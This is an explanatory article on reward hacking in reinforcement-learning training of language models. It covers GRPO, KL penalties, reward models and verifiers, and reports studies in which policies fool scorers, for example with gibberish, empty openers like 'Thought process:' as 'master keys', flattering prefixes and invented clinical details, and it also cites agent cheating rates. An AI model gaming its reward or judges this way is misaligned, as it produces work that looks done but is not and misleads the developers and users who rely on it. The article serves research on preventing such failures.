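# Why scalar reward models get hacked, and what checking the solution process against a reference changes

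## What is being scored when a language model is trained with rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own outputs. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scorer outside the model gives each answer a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers do this after the model has learned to write by predicting text. They first used it mainly to make models helpful to talk to, and since about 2024 they have also used it heavily to improve their mathematics and coding.

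The reward stands in for something the developers care about but can't measure directly on every answer, such as whether an argument is sound. It is never a perfect substitute, so training tends to produce outputs that score well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The reward can come from a neural network trained on human preferences, or from a program that compares the final answer with one known to be correct. Some researchers go further and compare the steps of a solution with a worked solution they trust, hoping that this check is harder to fool. Whether it is depends on exactly what the scorer checks and how training uses the reward.

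### One training step

The model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and therefore to every possible output. A *rollout* is an output sampled from the policy during training, including its written reasoning.

A widely used procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For concreteness, take a prompt that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses as an example: find the sum of all primes below 20. The answer is 77. The policy writes a group of rollouts, say eight. Suppose the scorer gives 1 to each rollout that ends in 77 and 0 to the rest, and that two of the eight get there. The average reward is then 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group:

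$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \delta}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $s$ is the standard deviation, $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the rollout's *advantage*. In the example, the two correct rollouts get about +1.73 and the six wrong ones about −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in those with a negative advantage. It also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its value at sampling time, moving it further in the same direction doesn't improve the training objective. The policy then samples again and the cycle repeats, often many times over the same questions.

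Older methods trained a second network, the critic, to predict each rollout's reward, and compared the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO compares it with the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need a critic. However, *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative to GRPO's clipping, notes that the resulting estimate is only as informative as the group's size and the spread of its rewards allow. If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards give no signal for updating the policy.

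The subtraction also makes the absolute level of a score irrelevant. Adding ten points to all eight rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, so a scorer that scores every rollout too high by the same amount does no harm. The scorer contributes only the order of rollouts to the same prompt and the relative size of the gaps between their scores. Ranking a worse rollout above a better one pushes the policy the wrong way.

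GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whatever that token contributed to the result. *FIPO* (2026) points this out and proposes a finer way of assigning credit. Suppose a rollout wrongly lists 1 as a prime, then leaves the 1 out when adding. It ends in 77, the correct answer, and gets a positive advantage, so the update makes both mistakes more likely, along with everything else in the text.

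### The KL penalty

Nothing so far stops the policy from drifting a long way from the fluent model it started as. Many training recipes therefore charge it for the distance. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left( \pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}} \right)$$

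where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\pi_\theta$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference policy, usually the one that training started from. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far apart the two are. To compute it, sample outputs from the current policy, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is now than it was under the starting policy, and average. The result is zero before training begins. The developer chooses $\beta$, which sets how much reward the policy has to gain to justify a given amount of movement.

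*DeepSeekMath* puts the penalty in the training loss rather than the reward, so the advantages remain a plain comparison of scores. Other GRPO variants drop the penalty. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), for instance, omits it for simplicity and to save memory. Where the penalty is present, it limits how far training can move the policy to raise its score, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. Researchers also use KL divergence as a measurement, plotting reward against it to see what happens as *optimisation pressure* grows, that is, as training pushes the policy further towards high rewards.

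### Fitting a reward model to preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its number from a *scalar reward model*. People look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. They never write down a score. To get from picks to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each output $i$ has a hidden strength $r_i$, and that the probability of a person preferring output $i$ to output $j$ is

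$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \quad \text{with} \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores should each win half of their comparisons. An output that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher about 95%.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns the network's final internal state into one number. As Lambert sets out, developers train it by minimising

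$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

over a large set of human choices. If the network scores the chosen output two points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it has them the wrong way round by two points, the loss is about 2.13, and training shifts the weights to bring the chosen output up and the rejected one down. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so here too the absolute level means nothing. *DeepSeekMath* remarks on how well this suits GRPO: the reward model learned by comparing outputs to the same question, and GRPO uses it to compare outputs to the same question.

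Once the policy's training starts, people no longer judge its outputs. The reward model scores each rollout using only the prompt and the rollout itself. If the prompt has a correct answer, the reward model either has some information about that answer in its weights or scores the rollout without it. The labels used to train the reward model also record which output a person preferred but not why, so the learned score can become inaccurate when the policy is optimized against it.

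### Checking against a reference answer

For questions with a definite answer, developers can skip the learned network. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an *outcome verifier* computes the reward instead. In the primes example, the policy puts its final answer in a box, a short program extracts it, and the reward is 1 if the answer is 77. The rest of the rollout doesn't affect the reward. For code, a test suite replaces the reference answer. In Lambert's example, a function should return the $n$th Fibonacci number, and the verifier checks that inputs 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. The reward is commonly 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed. The rest of the training step is unchanged.

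An outcome verifier can itself be a learned model. Many answers have several correct forms, and two equal matrices or piecewise functions can look very different when written out. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) collected 168 cases in which a rule-based checker, math-verify, disagreed with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 about whether an answer matched the reference. Judged against human labels, o3 was right in 94% of them. That figure covers only the disagreements, so it isn't o3's overall accuracy, but it suggests that a good outcome verifier for complicated answers may well be a learned model. Unlike a scalar reward model, such a verifier is given the correct answer to compare against.

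### Two axes

A scorer can judge the result or the steps, and it can use learned weights alone or also check against a reference. People often confuse these two choices, which together give four kinds of scorer.

| | Learned weights alone | A reference to check against |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores the final answer or the output as a whole** | Scalar reward model: takes in the prompt and the output, and returns a score learned from preferences | Outcome verifier: compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs a test suite |
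| **Scores the steps** | Process reward model (PRM): estimates from its own weights whether each step is correct | Process verifier: checks the steps against a reference trace, criteria for the particular problem, or an exact oracle |

A *reference trace* is a worked solution, trusted to be correct, whose steps a checker can compare with those of a rollout. An exact oracle, such as a proof checker, determines whether a step is valid. A scalar reward model takes in any reasoning in the output but gives the whole output a single score, so it is in the top row.

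The columns group scorers by what they have available when they score, regardless of what went into their training. Lambert describes the outcome reward model as a network that learns from solutions labelled right or wrong by their final answer. Making those labels required reference answers, but the trained network has no reference and uses its weights to estimate the chance that a solution is correct. It therefore belongs in the left column with the scalar reward model, although its name makes it sound like an outcome verifier. A PRM belongs there too, even if its step labels came from careful checking.

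All four scorers return numbers. A PRM returns one for each step, and developers either combine these into a single reward or reward each step separately. A process verifier that finds nine sound steps out of ten might return 0.9 if the rule is to average, or 0 if every step must pass. Either way, the verifier checks the whole chain of reasoning, but the policy is trained to increase the resulting number. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about the main training schemes, including RLHF and RLVR. They argue that each reduces to an evaluator that assigns a real number to a prompt and an output, and that this number is an imperfect summary of what the developers want.

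Researchers tend to explain the failures of scalar reward models by how the score is produced, so "scalar versus process" is a poor name for the difference that matters. Aggarwal and colleagues, for example, attribute the weakness of these models to scoring without reasoning first. Their remedy is a language model that reasons before it compares rollouts, and its verdicts are still turned into rewards.

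Replacing a scalar reward model with a process verifier means moving from the top left cell of the table to the bottom right, which changes two things at once. If hacking then falls, the cause might be scoring the steps, having a reference, or the combination. To tell these apart, an experiment has to include at least one of the other two cells, and ideally both.

### Reward hacking

The *proxy reward* is the number used in training, and the *true reward* is the quality that number is supposed to measure. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the problem as models converging on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward". Wang and colleagues cite a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which optimising the proxy has to make the true reward worse. The looser definition is more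 useful for language models, since training has gone wrong if half of it raises only the proxy reward, even if the model's real ability doesn't fall.

The definition concerns a trend over training. A single bad output that the scorer accepts is a *false positive*, and almost any scorer produces a few. False positives become hacking when the policy learns to produce them often. Detecting this requires some estimate of the true reward that isn't used in training, such as human grading or a set of hidden tests.

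The best-known example predates today's language models and doesn't involve a learned scorer. In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it still scored about 20% higher on average than human players without ever finishing the race.

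Cheating of this kind persists in the newest systems. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security startup Gray Swan, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of agent runs on ordinary tasks and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the bottom of the same ranking with 62.8%, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). These finished agents differ in far more than the rewards their developers trained them on, so we can't use their cheating rates to tell whether one kind of scorer leads to less hacking than another.

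## Why does optimisation exploit a learned scalar score?

A reward model can agree with people about almost every output the policy writes and still be a bad training signal. Training shifts probability towards the highest-scoring outputs, so a few overrated ones can be enough to make the policy worse. The KL-penalised objective is simple enough that we can calculate exactly when such outputs come to dominate what the policy writes.

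### The optimum of the penalised objective

Take a single prompt and write $r(y)$ for the score of output $y$. To find the best possible policy under the KL-penalised objective, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ again the starting policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \quad \text{with} \quad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective makes the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel, and for any policy $\pi$

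$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

This reweighting, known as exponential tilting, multiplies each output's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. A score of 5 gives a factor of about 148 when $\beta$ is 1, and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.5. Real training only approximates the tilt, because it takes a limited number of gradient steps on weights that all prompts share. The tilt is still a standard idealisation, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole analysis on it.

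### A rare output with an inflated score

Suppose the starting policy gives a good answer with probability 0.5, a bad answer with probability 0.499, and an exploit with probability 0.001. The exploit is a worthless output that the reward model scores 5, while good answers score 1 and bad answers score 0. The optimum for three values of $\beta$ is as follows.

| | Good | Bad | Exploit | Average score | KL divergence |
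|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 61.7% | 37.4% | 0.9% | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 67.7% | 24.9% | 7.4% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 14.1% | 1.9% | 84.0% | 4.34 | 5.4 |

The average score rises with each row of the table, but the share of good answers rises at first and then collapses. Anyone watching only the score would think the answers were still improving.

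As $\beta$ falls, an output gains probability only while its score is above the current average, because the derivative of $\log \pi^*(y)$ with respect to $1/\beta$ is $r(y)$ minus the average score. At first the average is below 1, so good answers, which score 1, gain probability. The exploit then raises the average, which passes 1 at the turning point, a $\beta$ of about 1.04. As $\beta$ falls further, good answers score below average and lose probability.

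The exploit overtakes the good answers once

$$\beta < \frac{r_{\text{exploit}} - r_{\text{good}}}{\log\left( \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{good}) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{exploit}) \right)}$$

which here is $4 / \log 500$, or about 0.64. Rarity enters this formula only through a logarithm. Making the exploit ten times rarer moves the threshold from 0.64 to 0.47, so it's a weak protection. It does make the exploit hard to notice, though: someone who reads 500 outputs from the starting policy has a 61% chance of never meeting it.

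### The same exploit under a 0/1 check

Suppose we replace the reward model with a verifier that returns only 0 or 1. It gives good answers 1 and bad answers 0, but it also wrongly gives the exploit 1. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, good answers have 87.9% of the probability and the exploit has 0.2%. Both get the same score, so the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and good answers stay 500 times more common than the exploit however small $\beta$ gets.

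A tie is much less reassuring on a hard prompt. Suppose good answers start with a probability of 0.001, the exploit starts with 0.05, and all other answers are bad. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, the exploit's probability rises to 27.9%, while that of good answers rises to only 0.6%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the exploit's probability approaches 98%.

An unbounded score can rank an exploit above a correct answer, and enough optimisation will then find the exploit even if it was extremely rare at first. If a check has a maximum score that correct answers reach, an exploit can at most tie with a correct answer. Optimisation still favours whichever of the tied outputs the policy can produce more easily, and on hard problems that may well be the exploit.

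In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) restate a general rule from earlier work that, at the optimum, two outputs with the same reward keep their initial relative odds for every $\beta$. They then show that actual training departs from this rule. Without a KL penalty, gradient steps on a single prompt widen the lead of whichever of two tied outputs is already more common. Prompts also share weights, so each prompt whose checker accepts a particular wrong answer makes that answer more likely on all prompts, and each prompt whose checker rejects it makes it less likely.

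To measure this, they trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, few enough to compute every probability exactly. The verifier accepted one wrong answer per problem. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared one accepted wrong answer, the average rose to 16.0%, but the runs varied widely and the median fell below 12.8%. With a learning rate three times larger, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. A false positive that works on many prompts is therefore worse than the tie in the formula suggests. The size of these effects could be quite different in a larger model than in this toy one.

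Learned scores also differ between equally correct answers. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, which has several correct answers. Skywork V1, one of the reward models they tested, scored Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won a title. Jack Sock, who hadn't, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. A policy trained on such scores can learn whatever pattern produces these differences.

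Their remedy is to estimate how uncertain each score is and group scores that are too close to tell apart. In a test that mixed a reward for following instructions with a spurious reward for style, training on the raw scores led the policy to overdo the style and follow the instructions less well. Grouping largely prevented this. It might not stop the exploit in the worked example, because the exploit's score is so far above the others that it would probably be in a group of its own.

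### Where the overrated outputs come from

If an output appears once in a thousand samples, a reward model's training data contain little evidence about it, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that optimisation moves the policy into regions where the scorer had few training examples.

Ordinary tests miss the problem for the same reason. In the worked example, the exploit's score is wrong by 5 points but adds only 0.025 to the mean squared error over the starting policy's outputs, so a developer would reasonably conclude that the reward model was excellent.

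Dandapanthula and colleagues tested a case very like this one. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had endorsed a wrong answer. It could choose only between the right answer and the user's, and it chose the wrong one 3.1% of the time. A judge instructed to reward agreement with the user then scored the answers. Tilting the model towards the judge's scores, with a $\beta$ of 0.25 in the notation used here, raised the error rate to 37.7%. The researchers then obtained correct labels for a sample of the original model's answers and replaced the judge's scores with them. After 256 labels the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of the sampled answers were right and so few of the labels applied to wrong answers.

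Selection causes trouble even when no single output is badly overrated. Suppose that each score is the true quality plus independent random noise. The outputs with the highest scores will tend to be good, but they will also tend to be lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for normally distributed quality $X$ and noise $Z$: an output that scores $s$ points above the average is better than average by only

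$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

points. If quality and noise vary equally, half of any gain in score is an illusion. However, the other half is real, so this kind of error makes the true reward lag behind the proxy without ever making it fall. To get a fall, the errors have to become worse among high-scoring outputs. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score length highly, and the policy can then write answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps.

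### When can a proxy not be hacked?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies whether a proxy can be simpler than the true reward without ever rewarding a worse policy more than a better one. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if, for some pair of policies, one has the higher average proxy reward and the other has the higher average true reward. The main theorem is that if the available policies include an open set (roughly, a region in which every policy can change slightly in any direction), and neither reward is constant there, then the proxy and true reward are unhackable only if they rank all those policies identically.

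This is stricter than it sounds, because policies are random. For example, if outputs A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the proxy ranks them correctly. But a policy that writes A 55% of the time and C otherwise has a higher proxy reward than one that always writes B (0.55 against 0.5), and a lower true reward (0.55 against 0.6). For a single prompt, the only proxies that avoid this problem are the true reward and versions of it that are multiplied by a positive number, shifted by a constant, or both. GRPO's normalisation removes both of these changes.

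Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs an extra condition to rule out a degenerate case. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot cleans some subset of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. The result for finite sets doesn't cover ordinary language model training, because a model's probabilities vary continuously.

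I think it would be a mistake to read too much into the theorem.

It shows that a harmful pair of policies exists, but not that training would move from one to the other, and Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". It also can't distinguish between the scorers compared here, because a process verifier with a single false positive is hackable too. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test that counts training as hacking only if the policy ends with a lower true reward than it started with. By that test, the worked example counts as hacking at $\beta = 0.5$ but not at $\beta = 1$.

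### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is the usual defence, and the worked example suggests that it works if $\beta$ is large enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on how the scoring errors are distributed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

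Suppose, for example, that outputs scoring above $t$ have probability $1/t^2$ at the start, and that the new policy writes them with probability $10/t$. This adds at least about 10 points to the average score, whatever $t$ is. The KL divergence is about 0.08 when $t$ is 1,000 and about 0.00015 when $t$ is a million. The policy behaves almost exactly as before but on rare occasions writes an output with an extremely high score. If errors cause those scores, the true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

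With light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in score. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without bound.

Real reward models seem to fall into the safer, light-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two open reward models and found the results mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated. Using the best of these 1% of the time would require 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.03. They warn that future reward sources could behave differently.

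A scorer with a maximum, such as a 0/1 verifier, rules out the catastrophic case but not ordinary hacking. No score in the worked example exceeds 5, yet optimisation still favours the exploit. The theorem about light tails doesn't apply there because it assumes that error is independent of quality, and in the example all the error falls on a worthless output. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice too.

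### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this in language models, in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

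They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy's weights alone. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these curves fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

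The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas, $a$ sets the initial gain and $b$ sets how quickly errors reduce it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Beyond the peak, the gold reward falls while the proxy reward continues to rise. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

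Adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score at that divergence stayed the same. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found that KL penalties and two other common regularisers made only a marginal difference to how policies searched for loopholes in simulated rule systems.

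The experiment is old by the standards of the field, and its policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters. But *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in legal reasoning models whose reward favoured the surface features of legal writing. Part of that fall came from the policy switching to a different kind of output, rather than from a loss of ability.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to a question that the original study had left open: how does the achievable gain depend on the amount of preference data? They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed roughly

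$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards, and $p$ the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $K$ is smaller, the policy could usefully move further. If $\log(pM)$ is smaller, the data have no more to offer, and moving further only risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

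This makes the peak predictable from the data, rather than something to find by experiment. It's also rather discouraging, because logarithms grow slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

The measured peaks fit the formula well. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish the two logarithmic forms for that proxy. Some of the original limits remain. The true reward is still the output of a model, and the study reweighted or selected from a fixed pool of sampled responses instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning. The formula gives a ceiling on the gain but doesn't describe how fast the true reward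 falls once optimisation goes too far.

### Larger reward models, ensembles and better-placed labels

Larger reward models help, but a smaller error mostly postpones the problem. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so the peak was higher and came later. More training data also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Suppose a better reward model scores the exploit 3 instead of 5. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, good answers now have 80.4% and the exploit only 8.8%. At 0.25, the exploit is back to 85.4%. Halving the exploit's lead over good answers halves the $\beta$ at which it takes over, but it will still take over at a low enough $\beta$ unless the lead is removed entirely.

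Another common idea is to average the scores of several reward models, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explored as a way to improve RLHF. If one of five models scores the exploit 5 and the others score it 0, the average is 1, which is no higher than a good answer's score. If all five score it 5, the average is still 5, so averaging doesn't help.

Ensemble members share errors often enough to matter. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, because some errors appeared in every member. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the best one if the members' errors average out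 to zero, and otherwise approaches the policy that is best for their shared bias.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put numbers on this. If each of $J$ scorers has error variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then the variance of the averaged error is

$$\sigma^2 \left( \frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho \right)$$

If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five scorers cuts the error variance to 60% of its original value, and adding more scorers cannot cut it below 50%. A policy can exploit the remaining error more by searching over more candidates. When it draws $K$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score, the bound on how much that score overstates quality grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log K}$, so it doubles between 10 candidates and 10,000.

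Disagreement between the scorers reveals only the errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't identify a shared error. Five scorers that all overrate an output by 4 points give the same scores as five accurate scorers rating an output that is 4 points better. Telling these cases apart requires some outside information about quality.

One way to get that information is to collect fresh labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate from their reinforcement learning curve that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold reward. The estimate rests on assumptions they didn't test, and each round requires another batch of labels and another training run.

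Dandapanthula and colleagues instead choose more carefully which outputs to label before the final training run. They sample outputs that a policy would probably produce after being optimised against the current scorer or a slightly different one. In the trivia experiment, 256 labels chosen this way reduced the error rate to 2.1%, compared with more than 33% for the same number of ordinary labels.

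The researchers also tried the method on a more realistic task, writing clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. A stronger model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the researchers then trained the policy against the revised judge. With eight ordinary samples, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. With eight notes from the new sampling method, it fell to 1.0%, and overall quality rose slightly. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rated quality instead of physicians, so the ratings may contain shared errors.

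## Does checking only the final answer against a reference solve the problem?

An outcome verifier checks every rollout against a reference answer, which is outside information about quality. If a program compares the policy's final answer with 77, a confident tone or a longer explanation earns nothing. But any accepted answer earns full reward, however the policy produced it. The policy can solve the problem, guess, reach the right answer by invalid reasoning, or write a wrong answer that the checker accepts. How easy it is to get a wrong answer accepted depends a lot on whether the checker is a program or a language model.

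### Programs that reject correct answers

Programs that check mathematical answers against a reference rarely accept a wrong answer. They more often reject a correct one because it is in an unexpected form. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, collected 8,000 answers to problems from four training datasets and had GPT-4o label which ones matched the reference. They then ran three widely used checkers on the answers from the strongest model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only about 86% of the correct answers, and 78% on one of the harder datasets. Such checkers can, for example, treat 3 hours and 180 minutes as different answers. They also rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, because strong models solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

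Small differences in a checker's settings greatly affect which answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit that gave four checker configurations the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Spaces and punctuation caused most of the failures in one configuration. The audit also found that one setup wrongly accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger.

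Test suites for code tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong code, since they try only a few inputs. In another study from the survey, an automated attacker searched for wrong patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

If a checker rejects a correct answer, the update makes that answer less likely, but the policy can often avoid rejection by writing the answer differently. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested an extreme case by training two small models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than they would have with an accurate checker.

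This escape isn't always available. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the policy learns nothing from that subject. Gupta and Joshi also cite a training run in which repairing a checker's natural false rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. So false rejections can harm training, but they don't let the policy earn reward for wrong answers.

### Language models that accept wrong answers

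Huang and colleagues used a language model to recover correct answers that a checking program had missed. The model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reviewed only the answers the program had rejected. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO using both checkers, averaged 58.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.1% when trained with the program alone.

They then fine-tuned the reviewing model, which raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on answers that the program had rejected. But after about 450 training iterations with the improved reviewer, the reward rose sharply above GPT-4o's separate grading of the same policy, and accuracy then collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish.

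Afterwards the researchers tried 13 kinds of fake answer on a range of verifiers. Fine-tuning the reviewer had raised the success rate of prefixes such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct" from 21.7% to 35.0%. But it had cut the success rate of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, even though gibberish is one of the exploits the policy found. These rates therefore don't fully explain why training led to exploits of one reviewer and not the other. Luck may have played a part, since a policy has to produce an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it.

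The fake answers almost never worked on two verifiers that gave a verdict without reasoning first. Aggarwal and colleagues recommended reasoning first to fix the weakness of scalar reward models, but it may also make verifiers easier to fool with fake answers.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an even simpler failure, discovered when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and had to decide whether the response matched the reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openings such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", with no solution after them, but the judge kept accepting them.

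The researchers call such responses master keys. They tested ten of them, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on five benchmarks. On a benchmark of questions from many subjects, judges accepted them at these rates:

| Judge | Average over ten master keys | Most effective master key |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
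| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
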